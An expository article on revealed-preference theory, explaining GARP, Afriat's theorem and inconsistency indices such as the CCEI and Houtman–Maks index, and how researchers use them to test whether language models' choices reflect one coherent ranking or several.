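# Do a language model's choices come from one preference or several? Revealed-preference tests on subsampled choices

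## What does it mean for a language model's choices to reveal a preference?

Revealed preference is a method from economics for inferring what a chooser prefers from its choices alone. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same price, an economist records that she preferred tea, whatever she might say. The method requires knowing which option was chosen and which options were available, called the menu. The chosen option then counts as revealed preferred to everything else on that menu.

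Researchers now apply the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because asking a model about its values works badly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the values a model reports fail to predict its later judgments. Choices look like better evidence if they are consistent, but often they are not.

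Economists describe a consistent chooser by a utility function, which gives each option a number such that the chooser always takes the available option with the highest number. Suppose a model is offered two options at a time and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Write u(A) for the number given to A. The first two choices require u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), so u(A) must exceed u(C), but the third choice requires u(C) > u(A). Only the order of the numbers matters in this argument, so no ranking of A, B and C fits all three choices. Giving all three options the same number would fit them, since an indifferent chooser may take anything, but it would fit any other set of choices equally well and so predict nothing. Setting that case aside, the three choices are not rationalizable, which means that no single utility function could have produced them.

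Real language models can make choices that form a cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable model from OpenAI, which of two people should be sacrificed in dilemmas about a runaway car. Over repeated questions, the model tended to choose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the male executive rather than the old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the male athlete.

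### Three explanations for a cycle

The most familiar explanation for a cycle is that the model has one ranking and applies it with errors. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C, and gets each choice wrong one time in ten, independently. A cycle appears if the model errs only on the choice between A and C, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The opposite cycle appears if it errs on both of the other choices and gets A against C right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. A model with a consistent ranking would therefore produce a cycle in 9% of such triples. Repeating the questions exposes these errors, because the model would pick A over C about ninety times in a hundred.

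Most work on language models assumes that a model's choices come from one preference. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, fits a single set of utility weights to each model setting, on the ground that one model is not a population of different decision-makers.

Chawla and colleagues dispute that, arguing that a model may hold several coherent rankings and switch between them. Suppose it answers a third of the time from the ranking A-B-C, a third from B-C-A and a third from C-A-B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each answer comes from a coherent ranking, yet the majority answers form a cycle, and asking more often only makes the cycle clearer. Condorcet described the same effect among voters in 1785. Chawla and colleagues think language models are likely to show it, because developers train them on text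 by millions of authors with incompatible values and then on ratings from many annotators who may not share a standard. This is a reason to look for several rankings but only weak evidence that they exist, since training could just as well blend these values and standards into one compromise ranking.

The absence of a cycle also doesn't show that a model has only one ranking. If a model answers from one ranking 70% of the time and from a second ranking 30% of the time, the majority answer on every pair follows the first ranking. The majority answers then contain no cycle and don't reveal the second ranking.

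A third possibility is that the model has no ranking, because its answers depend on something other than the options. For example, a model that always picks the first option in the prompt would choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", which is a cycle. Reversing the order within each pair would reverse the cycle. Real models are rarely this simple, though some come close in some cases. In one set of moral dilemmas, Wasson and colleagues found that a version of xAI's Grok treated physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrong. When they swapped the order of the two situations in each prompt, physical harm became the second-least bad, and most of the other kinds changed rank too.

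In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, the economist Annie Liang (2016) points out that, for human choosers, the first two explanations, error and multiple preferences, call for different predictions and different judgments about what is good for the chooser. If a language model has one ranking and makes errors around it, averaging its answers is the right way to recover that ranking. But if the model switches between rankings, the average may describe none of them, and any single answer a user gets comes from one of the rankings rather than from the average.

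### Why several rankings explain too much

The second explanation can fit any pattern of choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied choosers who may use different rankings for different menus. For N options, N rankings trivially suffice, because each option can be put at the top of its own ranking and every choice credited to the ranking that has the chosen option first. They show that N − 1 rankings are enough, and that as N grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need that many. An explanation that uses fewer rankings is therefore more informative.

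The problem is worse when every menu has only two options. Whichever option a model picks, the choice agrees with either a given ranking or its exact reverse. If the model can switch freely between these two rankings from one question to the next, they can explain any set of pairwise answers, including answers chosen by coin flip. A claim that a model has several rankings therefore rules out any answers only if it also restricts when each ranking applies.

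One restriction is to draw the ranking behind each choice at random from the same distribution. Economists call this a random utility model, and it limits how often the language model can choose each option. Another restriction is to apply one ranking to a whole block of choices. A unit is the source of a block whose choices must be kept together, such as one complete run of a model through a questionnaire. A type is a group of units whose pooled choices one utility function can rationalize. If one run picks A over B and B over C, and a second run picks C over A, each run is consistent on its own, but the pooled choices form a cycle, so the two runs cannot share a type.

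The question a study can answer depends on its unit of analysis. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) uses whole models as units, which bears on whether different models share a preference ranking. Testing whether a single model has several rankings requires units within that model, which can be separate runs, prompts, or personas it is instructed to adopt.

### How researchers read a choice from a model

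Someone has to decide what counts as a choice in a language model's text. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Because of this sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model puts 70% on "1" and 30% on "2", it will answer "1" about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows the probabilities. At temperature zero, the procedure takes the most probable token, which makes the answers steadier but means that a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same answer.

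The simplest way to measure a model's choice is to let it answer many times and record what it writes. Chawla and colleagues did this with seven models and four sets of 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs in each set. They presented every pair in four wordings and in both orders, and sampled several answers for each combination. They labelled the options with random letters so that a preference for the letter A would not be mistaken for a preference for an option. They discarded any answer that named neither label.

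The other way is to stop before the sampling step and read the probabilities directly. Wasson and colleagues showed each model two numbered situations, asked which was morally worse, and told it to respond with only a number. They then took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token and rescaled them to add up to one. The rescaling changed little, because the two digits together held on average more than 98% of the probability in all five models. This method gets from one query a probability that would otherwise take hundreds of samples to estimate.

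First-token probabilities show how a model answers before any reasoning, and models that write out their reasoning first can reach different conclusions. To use these probabilities, Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off in all the models that offered it and leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not make the probabilities available. For a model that people mostly use with reasoning on, sampled answers are the safer guide.

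Both procedures force a choice, so the prompt doesn't allow "neither" or "it depends" as an answer. Without this rule there would often be nothing to analyse, because models frequently decline to choose in hard ethical cases or describe their pick as random. But a model with no preference between two options must still name one, and that answer is recorded in the same way as any other. Forced choice can therefore produce cycles among options that the model treats as equal. Repeating the question helps here too, because an indifferent model's answers should split close to 50–50, unless a habit such as favouring the first option skews them.

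Prompts introduce variation separate from sampling, and setting the temperature to zero does not remove it. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, offered pairs of gambles to ten versions of Meta's older Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and varied only the notation, writing a chance of winning as 7/24 or as 29.16%, and a prize as "5.00 dollars" or "$5.00". These small changes could alter the answers considerably.

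A pairwise choice reveals one comparison, while a choice from a larger menu reveals several. In Seror's study, each prompt listed 100 options, each a set of answers to the same five moral questions, so a single pick placed one option above 99 others. Larger menus can also reveal inconsistencies that pairs alone would miss. Kalai and colleagues borrow an old example of a diner who orders chicken when the restaurant has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. No ranking allows this, because steak cannot be both below chicken and above it. The diner may still be sensible, if frog's legs on the menu are a sign of a good kitchen and so of better steak. A language model takes in the whole prompt at once, so the other options on a list could similarly affect how it judges each one.

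### Preference in the "as if" sense

A language model prefers A to B, in the sense used here, if its choices look as if a ranking with A above B had produced them. None of these researchers claims that a model wants anything. Seror grants that a model's consistent moral answers may only imitate how people talk about morality, and Chawla and colleagues say they do not explain the mechanism inside the model. Song and colleagues compare their work to animal studies, in which biologists have tested whether fruit flies choose mates transitively and whether ants choose nest sites transitively, without settling what the insects experience.

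The as-if reading applies the same mathematics even to choices that we wouldn't ordinarily call preferences. In the car dilemmas, the chosen person is the one who dies, so a high utility number means the model is ready to sacrifice that person. Two of the four tasks that Chawla and colleagues used were factual, such as judging which of two cities has more people, and a ranking recovered from those answers is closer to a belief than to a taste.

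If a model's choices fit no ranking, then the model did not make them by consistently applying one to the options as described. But choices that do fit a ranking do not prove that the model applied that ranking. Wasson and colleagues note that a process with no moral content could produce a neat moral ranking. For example, a model that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would pass every test of consistency.

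### Where the tests come from

Economists developed revealed-preference tests for consumers long before language models existed. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a consumer who reveals one bundle of goods preferred to another should never reveal the reverse, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea from pairs to longer chains. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function exactly when no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference leads back to its start. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits Hal Varian's 1982 paper with the condition's current name, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the many versions that economists have since derived for other kinds of choice.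 Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, used the test to sort people into types, and found that four or five types were enough to account for 500 observations of Danish households buying milk. Avner Seror's work from 2025 onward repeats the sorting many times. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, draws many small random samples of choices, sorts the units into types afresh in each, and records how often any two units land in the same type. That paper studies grocery shoppers and people choosing between lotteries, but Seror had already used the procedure to compare language models.

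## When can one utility function explain a set of choices?

Economists first tested for rationalizable choices in shopping records, where the menu is every bundle of goods the shopper can afford. The prices and the budget determine this menu, so if we assume the shopper spent the whole budget, a record of one purchase needs only the prices and the quantities bought.

Suppose a shopper makes three purchases of two goods. In purchase A she buys one unit of the first good and four of the second, written (1,4), at prices of 1 and 2. In purchase B she buys (4,1) at prices of 2 and 1. In purchase C she buys (2,2) when both prices are 1. The table shows what each bundle costs at each set of prices.

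| | Bundle A (1,4) | Bundle B (4,1) | Bundle C (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in purchase A (1 and 2) | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Prices in purchase B (2 and 1) | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Prices in purchase C (1 and 1) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

When she bought A for 9, she could have bought B for 6, so A is revealed preferred to B. When she bought B for 9, she could have bought A for 6, so B is also revealed preferred to A. If she prefers more to less, no utility function fits both purchases. Purchase C is consistent with either one. She could have afforded C both other times, so A and B are each revealed preferred to C. When she bought C for 4, she could not afford A or B, which cost 5 each. One utility function can therefore explain A and C, and another can explain B and C, but none can explain all three.

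### Chains of purchases and GARP

Let c(t, s) be the cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t, so that c(t, t) is what the shopper spent on bundle t. Bundle t is directly revealed preferred to bundle s if c(t, s) ≤ c(t, t), and strictly revealed preferred if c(t, s) < c(t, t). She may have been indifferent between t and s if s would have cost exactly what she spent. But if s would have cost less, she could have bought s plus a little more of everything, which she would have liked better than s. She still chose t, so she must like t strictly better than s.

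These comparisons also form chains. If t is directly revealed preferred to r, and r to s, then t is revealed preferred to s, even if s was too expensive when she bought t. GARP rules out any chain that leads back to its start and contains a strict step. A loop made only of exact ties is allowed, because a shopper who is indifferent between the bundles could produce one.

Purchases A and B violate GARP with the shortest possible loop. Longer loops can exist without any short one. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, give an example with three goods:

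| | Bundle 1 (4,1,1) | Bundle 2 (1,4,1) | Bundle 3 (1,1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in purchase 1 (4, 1 and 5) | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Prices in purchase 2 (5, 4 and 1) | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Prices in purchase 3 (1, 5 and 4) | 13 | 25 | 22 |

Bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2, bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 3 to bundle 1. But no two of these purchases contradict each other, because in each pair only one bundle was affordable when the other was chosen. If three different people had made the purchases, any two of them could have the same utility function, but all three could not.

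With only two goods, choices cannot conflict only in longer loops, because any purchases that violate GARP include two that contradict each other directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a paper on using such theorems to evaluate AI systems, notes that an early test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 offered it only two goods at a time. That test therefore could not have detected conflicts that appear only in longer loops. With more goods, whether such conflicts are possible depends on the prices. *Transitivity of preferences* derives a condition on the prices, checked for three purchases at a time, under which checking longer chains adds nothing to comparing purchases in pairs.

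Human data suggest that longer loops are worth looking for. Aguiar and colleagues cite household surveys and experiments in which people often violated GARP but mostly satisfied the weaker condition that no two purchases conflict. They also prove that purchases satisfying the weaker condition can always be explained by several "selves" within the chooser, each with its own utility function, and a voting rule, such as majority rule, that settles each comparison. As with the other results here, this shows only that the chooser acts as if it had these selves. A long loop without any direct conflict is therefore compatible with several selves, but a single self that makes mistakes could produce the same loop.

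### Afriat's theorem

It's not surprising that a shopper who maximises a utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's contribution was to prove the converse, that GARP is the only restriction. For any finite list of purchases, the following are equivalent:

1. Some utility function explains every purchase, and for every bundle there is another one close by with a higher utility.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
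3. There is a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t) for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [c(t, s) − c(t, t)].
4. Some continuous and concave utility function that always increases with the quantity of each good explains every purchase.

The condition in (1) about nearby bundles excludes a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles. In the inequalities in (3), u(t) is the utility of bundle t, and λ(t) is roughly the extra utility that one more unit of money would have given her when she bought t. The term in square brackets is how much more bundle s would have cost than t at that time. The utility of s can be at most the utility of t plus this extra cost, converted into utility by λ(t). If s was cheaper, the term is negative, and s must have lower utility than t.

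The inequalities have no solution for purchases A and B. They require u(B) ≤ u(A) − 3λ(A) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 3λ(B). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3 × [λ(A) + λ(B)], which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The proof that (1) implies (2) is short. If the shopper chose t when s cost no more, then t has at least as much utility as s. If s cost strictly less, she could also afford a better bundle near s, so t has strictly more utility than s. A loop of these comparisons with at least one strict step would make the first bundle's utility greater than itself, which is impossible.

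Getting from (2) to (3) is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues build the numbers from the top down, after sorting the purchases into layers. The top layer holds every purchase that has nothing strictly above it in any chain. The next layer holds those with only top-layer purchases strictly above them, and so on. Purchases in the top layer get u = 0 and λ = 1. Each lower layer gets a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities that compare its bundles with purchases in higher layers.

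Each lower purchase then needs a λ large enough for the comparisons in the other direction. Such a λ always exists because the shopper could not afford any higher-layer bundle when she bought the lower one. If she could have, the lower bundle would have been revealed preferred to the higher one and would not be below it. The bracketed term is therefore positive, so a large enough λ satisfies the inequality. GARP is needed only for purchases in the same layer. It ensures that neither bundle was strictly cheaper when she bought the other, so both can have the same u.

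For purchases A and C, the method starts with u(A) = 0 and λ(A) = 1. At A's prices, bundle C cost 3 less than she spent, so u(C) can be at most −3. At C's prices, bundle A cost 1 more than she spent, so with u(C) = −3 the other inequality is 0 ≤ −3 + λ(C), which λ(C) = 3 satisfies.

To get from (3) to (4), define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value, over all purchases t, of

u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of x at the prices of t − c(t, t)].

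For A and C, this gives the bundle (x₁, x₂) a utility equal to the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 9 and 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 15. Bundle A gets 0 and bundle C gets −3. When the shopper bought A, everything she could afford had x₁ + 2x₂ of at most 9, so nothing on that menu gets more than 0. When she bought C, everything she could afford had x₁ + x₂ of at most 4, so nothing on that menu gets more than −3. In the general proof, likewise, nothing on the menu for purchase t gets more than u(t), and the inequalities guarantee that bundle t gets exactly u(t).

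The last step, from (4) back to (1), is immediate, because a function that always increases gives every bundle a better one nearby.

### Why concavity can't be tested

A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. For example, half of one bundle combined with half of another must have at least the average utility of the two whole bundles. Any finite list of purchases consistent with (1) is also consistent with (4), even though concavity looks like a substantial claim about taste. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that GARP, which follows from such a weak assumption, is enough to guarantee a utility function with much stronger properties.

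This happens because the constructed function is the smallest of several linear functions, and any such function is concave. You cannot tell from purchases whether a shopper's actual utility function is concave. Suppose a shopper choosing between two goods dislikes variety, and her utility is the larger of the two quantities she buys. She gets 10 from ten units of either good but only 5 from five units of each, so her utility function is not concave. She always spends her whole budget on the cheaper good. A shopper whose utility is the sum of the two quantities, which is concave, would do the same. When the prices are equal, this second shopper is indifferent and may buy whatever the first one buys. So no list of the first shopper's purchases could rule out the second utility function, because a shopper with a fixed budget and fixed prices never has to buy the mixtures that the first shopper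 dislikes.

Whether concavity is testable depends on the menus. Dziewulski and colleagues note that it can become testable when the price of a good varies with the quantity, for example when heavy users of electricity pay a higher rate for each extra unit. If each extra unit instead costs less than the last, concavity still adds no testable restriction. Concavity also becomes testable with infinitely many purchases, because some infinite lists of purchases satisfy GARP but can't be explained by any increasing concave function.

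By Afriat's theorem, GARP and utility maximisation are equivalent, so, as Andrews notes, once a set of choices passes, no further test of those choices can show that the chooser was not maximising some utility function. But passing does not identify which function. For purchases A and C, u(C) = −4 and λ(C) = 4 also satisfy the inequalities. The resulting function ranks bundle B above bundle C, while the earlier one gives them the same utility. Passing also does not show that the function is a good one, and Andrews warns that a coherent AI system could still have terrible objectives.

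The theorem applies to any list of choices, so the researcher has to decide which choices belong in one list. For language models, Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. There is no obvious reason to expect the same utility function from a model told to plan a retirement and a model told to buy groceries. On this view, a violation in answers pooled across roles would show that the roles differ, though each role could still be perfectly consistent.

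### Checking a long list

Checking loops one at a time is impractical because the number of possible loops grows very quickly with the number of purchases. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to test whether a utility function can explain a set of purchases, without assuming a particular formula for that function. It uses an algorithm by Stephen Warshall to find the chains.

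The algorithm starts with a square table that has a row and a column for each purchase. It enters a 1 wherever the row's bundle is directly revealed preferred to the column's, and a 0 elsewhere. Then, for each purchase k in turn, it goes through every pair of purchases t and s and enters a 1 in row t, column s if there is already a 1 in row t, column k and in row k, column s. After the last k, the table has a 1 for every pair connected by a chain of any length. The purchases violate GARP if, for some t and s, there is a 1 in row t, column s and the bundle from s is directly and strictly revealed preferred to the bundle from t.

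In the three-good example, the table begins with 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 1. Chaining through purchase 1 adds 3 → 2, through purchase 2 adds 1 → 3, and through purchase 3 adds 2 → 1. The shopper spent 22 on bundle 1 when bundle 2 would have cost 13, so bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2. This strict preference and the chain from 2 to 1 together form a violation, which a direct comparison of purchases 1 and 2 would have missed.

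For n purchases, Warshall's algorithm checks n² pairs for each of n intermediate purchases, so a list of 100 takes n³, or a million, steps. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, give a method whose running time grows only with n². It collects the purchases into sets in which a chain of comparisons links every purchase to every other, then checks whether any comparison within a set is strict. Both methods are fast for one list, but the difference can add up when a study repeats the check thousands of times. Seror, for instance, runs Warshall's algorithm every time the sorting procedure tries to add a unit to a group.

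Neither algorithm uses the amount by which one bundle was cheaper than another. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) proves that changing the cost differences in Afriat's inequalities doesn't affect whether the inequalities have a solution, as long as each difference keeps its sign and zeros stay zero. The λs are then unnecessary, and one number per purchase is enough. In an equivalent version that Aguiar and colleagues credit to Varian, that number must be at least as high for t as for s whenever t is directly revealed preferred to s, and strictly higher when the preference is strict. The yes-or-no test requires only a list of which options were preferred to which, although measures of how badly choices fail it, such as the CCEI, also use the amounts.

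### Menus without prices

Most questions for language models have no prices. A model may have to choose from a list, such as which of two people to save or which of several policies to adopt. The chosen option is still revealed preferred to everything else on the list, but without prices we can't infer that any of these preferences is strict. In a shop, a bundle cheaper than the chosen one was strictly worse because the shopper could have spent the rest of the money on something better.

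Goods that come only in whole units cause this problem, as Dziewulski and colleagues show. Suppose a shopper buys one unit of the first good at prices of 3 and 2, and later one unit of the second good at prices of 2 and 3. She buys the more expensive good each time, so her purchases violate GARP. But a utility function equal to the total number of units explains both purchases. Each time she could afford only one unit, and the 1 she would have saved by choosing the cheaper good could not buy anything. She therefore got as much utility as she could, even though she spent more than she needed to.

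Without some source of strict preference, any set of choices passes the test, because a utility function can give every option the same number. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2017) extends Afriat's theorem to such menus and offers two ways to make the test meaningful.

A test can assume that some options are better than others for any sensible chooser. For gambles, a researcher might assume that everyone prefers a higher chance of winning the same prize. The test then counts an option as strictly worse than the chosen one if something on the menu was clearly better than it. Suppose someone takes tea when the alternative is coffee plus a pound, and takes coffee when the alternative is tea. The first choice implies that tea is strictly better than coffee, because tea is at least as good as coffee plus a pound, which is better than coffee alone.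 The second implies that coffee is at least as good as tea. The two choices therefore form a contradictory loop, even if the chooser may be indifferent between any two options on a menu. Nishimura, Ok and Quah prove that, whatever the options and menus are, choices fit a preference ranking that respects the assumed order if and only if they contain no such loops. Seror took a related approach in a moral survey of language models, building the menus to resemble budgets so that GARP would apply.

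This approach needs an order that everyone can accept. In a 2016 working version of the paper, Nishimura and colleagues discuss a policymaker who chooses positions on several issues, represented as points in a space. More spending or regulation is not better for everyone, and the policymaker's ideal point may be in the middle. Without an agreed order, complete indifference can again explain any set of choices. Many moral questions for language models also lack one. A researcher could assume that saving five people is better than saving four of the same five, but no similar assumption ranks saving an athlete against saving an executive.

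The other way is to assume that the chosen options are strictly better than the rejected ones. Marcel Richter found the exact condition for this in 1966 and called it the congruence axiom. If a chain leads from x to y and the chooser picks y from a menu that also contains x, the axiom requires the chooser to pick x from that menu too. The chooser can pick both because Richter's framework allows several choices from one menu and counts them as tied.

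When the record contains exactly one chosen option per menu, the congruence axiom rules out any cycle in the revealed preferences. The chooser cannot pick both x and y from a menu, so a chain from x to y followed by a choice of y over x always violates the axiom. One utility function can rank each chosen option strictly above the rest of its menu exactly when there is no such cycle. For purchases, the equivalent condition is the strong axiom, which treats every other affordable bundle as strictly worse than the one bought, even if it cost the same. A cycle made up entirely of such ties in cost passes GARP but fails the strong axiom.

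The proof for finite lists of options is much easier than Afriat's because it needs no λs. If there are no cycles, at least one option has nothing revealed preferred to it. If every option had another revealed preferred to it, moving up from option to option would eventually lead back to one already visited, which would be a cycle. We can therefore build a ranking by putting an option with nothing above it at the top, removing it from the list, and repeating with the rest. Every chosen option then ranks above everything else on its menu.

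### What the condition means for pairwise answers

Two answers to different pairwise questions can never conflict, because each compares only one pair of options. The smallest possible conflict is a cycle of three answers, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A set of pairwise questions therefore cannot detect inconsistency if its pairs form no cycles, as when no option appears twice.

If a model has answered every possible pair once, checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle had four options, with A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. The model has also compared A and C. If it picked C, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it picked A, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. For 50 items, there are 19,600 triples to check. If a researcher asks about only some of the pairs, a cycle of four can exist without a cycle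 of three, so the test must also look for longer cycles.

When a model answers every pair and its answers contain no cycles, the ranking is unique. The top option wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) write in *Recovering Utility* that preferences essentially are choices, because a preference ranking just records what the chooser would pick from each pair. Any utility function that puts the options in the same order explains the same answers. Measuring how much more a model prefers A to B therefore requires other data, such as choices between gambles or the frequency of each answer.

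### Ties in repeated answers

The strict version of the test treats every answer as a strict preference, which is a mistake if the model is indifferent but has to pick one option. If ties are allowed everywhere, though, no set of answers can fail the test. A researcher can ask each question many times and record both options as chosen when the answers are evenly split. But this requires a threshold for what counts as evenly split, and the threshold can itself create violations.

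Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These answers fit a single ranking, A-B-C, with errors that become rarer as the options get further apart. Now suppose the researcher counts an option as chosen if it gets at least 35% of the answers. A and B are then tied, and so are B and C, but A alone is chosen over C. The two ties imply that C is as good as A, so choosing A alone violates the congruence axiom. Recording the majority answer on each pair instead gives the ranking A-B-C, but it treats a 51–49 split as a strict preference, so small fluctuations in near-ties can produce cycles. No way of recording the answers seems to avoid both problems.

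### Why a model can pass on pairs and fail on larger menus

A model could pick A over B, B over C and A over C, and then pick B from a menu of all three. The pairwise choices contain no cycle and fit only the ranking A-B-C. Picking B from the full menu reveals a preference for B over A, which contradicts the first choice. A diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are on the menu is inconsistent in the same way.

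Pairwise questions test whether a model's comparisons fit together into a ranking. They cannot detect whether the comparison between two options changes when others are present, so testing that requires larger menus. Choosing x from one menu directly contradicts choosing y from another whenever x and y are different and both appear on both menus. Two pairwise menus that both contain x and y are the same question, so a direct contradiction can arise only if the model changes its answer on repetition. Larger menus can produce a contradiction across different questions, because they can share x and y and differ in everything else.

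If a model's pairwise answers on A, B and C form a cycle, no choice from the menu of all three can make its answers consistent, because whichever option it picks lost to one of the others in a pairwise choice.

Larger menus do not always make the test harder, though. If a model's favourite option is on every menu and the model always picks it, its choices cannot conflict, and they don't show how it ranks the rest. A single choice from a menu of 100 leaves the other 99 options unranked relative to each other. Ranking them requires menus without the favourite, and the choices can conflict only where those menus overlap. Whether passing the test is evidence of a stable ranking therefore depends on how the researcher chose the menus as well as on what the model picked.

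## How are near misses measured, and could random answers pass?

A GARP test is pass or fail, so a shopper who makes one small slip in a hundred purchases gets the same result as most shoppers who buy at random. Economists therefore use indices that measure how far a set of choices is from passing. A good score should be compared with the scores of random choices, because a random chooser may also score well if there are few choices or the menus hardly overlap.

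### The critical cost efficiency index

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973, is arguably the most common of these measures, according to Dziewulski and colleagues. It shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the violations disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, bundle t counts as revealed preferred to bundle s only if c(t, s) ≤ e × c(t, t), and as strictly preferred only if c(t, s) < e × c(t, t). The CCEI is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP.

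The shopper in the previous section spent 9 on A when B would have cost 6, and 9 on B when A would have cost 6. With e = 0.9, each budget shrinks to 8.1, which is still more than the 6 needed for the other bundle, so the contradiction remains. With e = 2/3, each budget shrinks to 6 and only just covers the other bundle. The bundles then tie, and GARP allows a loop of ties. At any larger e, both preferences are strict, so the CCEI is 2/3. Purchase C doesn't change this because its budget never covered A or B.

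Researchers often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies she could have reached the same level of well-being for less, yet no utility function fits her choices. The figure also doesn't match what she could have saved on the same bundles. In one of his examples, a consumer spends 1 on each of two bundles. The first would have cost 0.8 at the second's prices, and the second would have cost 0.5 at the first's. The CCEI is 0.8, but swapping the prices would have cut her total spending from 2 to 1.3, a saving of 35%.

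Polisson and Quah, in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), defend the index by interpreting it more exactly, and Echenique accepts their interpretation. If the CCEI is 0.8, then under some utility function the consumer never spent over 20% of her budget more than she needed to, and no utility function gives a lower limit that holds for all her purchases. The CCEI therefore describes her worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, not her total loss.

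### The money pump index

A loop of preferences breaks as soon as one of its steps disappears, so the CCEI depends only on the loop's weakest step. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum propose an index that adds up all the steps. They imagine a trader who buys each bundle when it is cheap and resells it to the consumer at the prices she was willing to pay. The trader could buy A for 6 at B's prices and sell it for 9, then buy B for 6 at A's prices and sell it for 9. The trader makes a profit of 6 and the consumer spends 18, so the money pump index is 1/3. For a longer loop, the index is the sum of c(t, t) − c(t, s) over its steps, divided by the total the consumer spends, where s is the next bundle in the loop after t.

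The two indices can differ widely. Suppose a consumer buys a first bundle for 0.1 when a second would also have cost 0.1, then buys the second for 0.1 when a third would also have cost 0.1. She then buys the third for 1 when the first would have cost 0.01. Shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the two ties and breaks the loop, so the CCEI is 1. But the trader could extract 0.99 of the 1.2 she spends, so the money pump index is 82.5%.

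Each loop has its own money pump index, so a long record of purchases needs some way to combine the indices. Echenique and colleagues studied the groceries of 494 American households over two years. They found violations in 396 households, with a typical index of about 6% of food spending. They reported means and medians, but 26 purchases allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible loops. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* shows that the mean and median are computationally hard to find. It proposes using the largest and smallest values instead, which are much easier to compute.

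### The Houtman–Maks index

The Houtman–Maks index is the size of the largest set of choices that one utility function can explain, though some authors report the number of choices left out instead. Unlike the CCEI and the money pump index, it doesn't need prices, only a list of which options the chooser preferred to which. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, draw each purchase as a point, with arrows to the bundles it is revealed preferred to, and look for the fewest points whose removal leaves no cycle. For purchases A, B and C, removing either A or B is enough, so the index is two out of three, but it doesn't identify which of those two purchases was the mistake.

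With pairwise questions, each answer is a single arrow, so the index counts removed arrows instead of removed points. If a model has answered every pair, this count equals the number of answers that disagree with the best-fitting ranking. In a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, removing any one of the three answers breaks the cycle, so three different rankings fit equally well.

On menus with more than two options, the Houtman–Maks index doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. It removes one choice whether a model picks its second-favourite of 100 options or its least favourite. The Swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015, instead counts how many options on the menu the best-fitting ranking places above the chosen one, so the first mistake counts as 1 and the second as 99. On pairwise questions every mistake counts as 1, so the Swaps index equals the number of answers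 that Houtman–Maks removes.

The Houtman–Maks index is also hard to compute. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, prove that no fast method can guarantee an approximation within a fixed factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The CCEI, by contrast, can be computed exactly and quickly. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, study a type of survey that Seror developed, in which each respondent has an unknown ideal answer. They find that testing whether all the answers are consistent is fast, but finding the largest consistent subset is not. Standard optimisation software can still find the Houtman–Maks index within seconds for records as short as those from a typical laboratory experiment.

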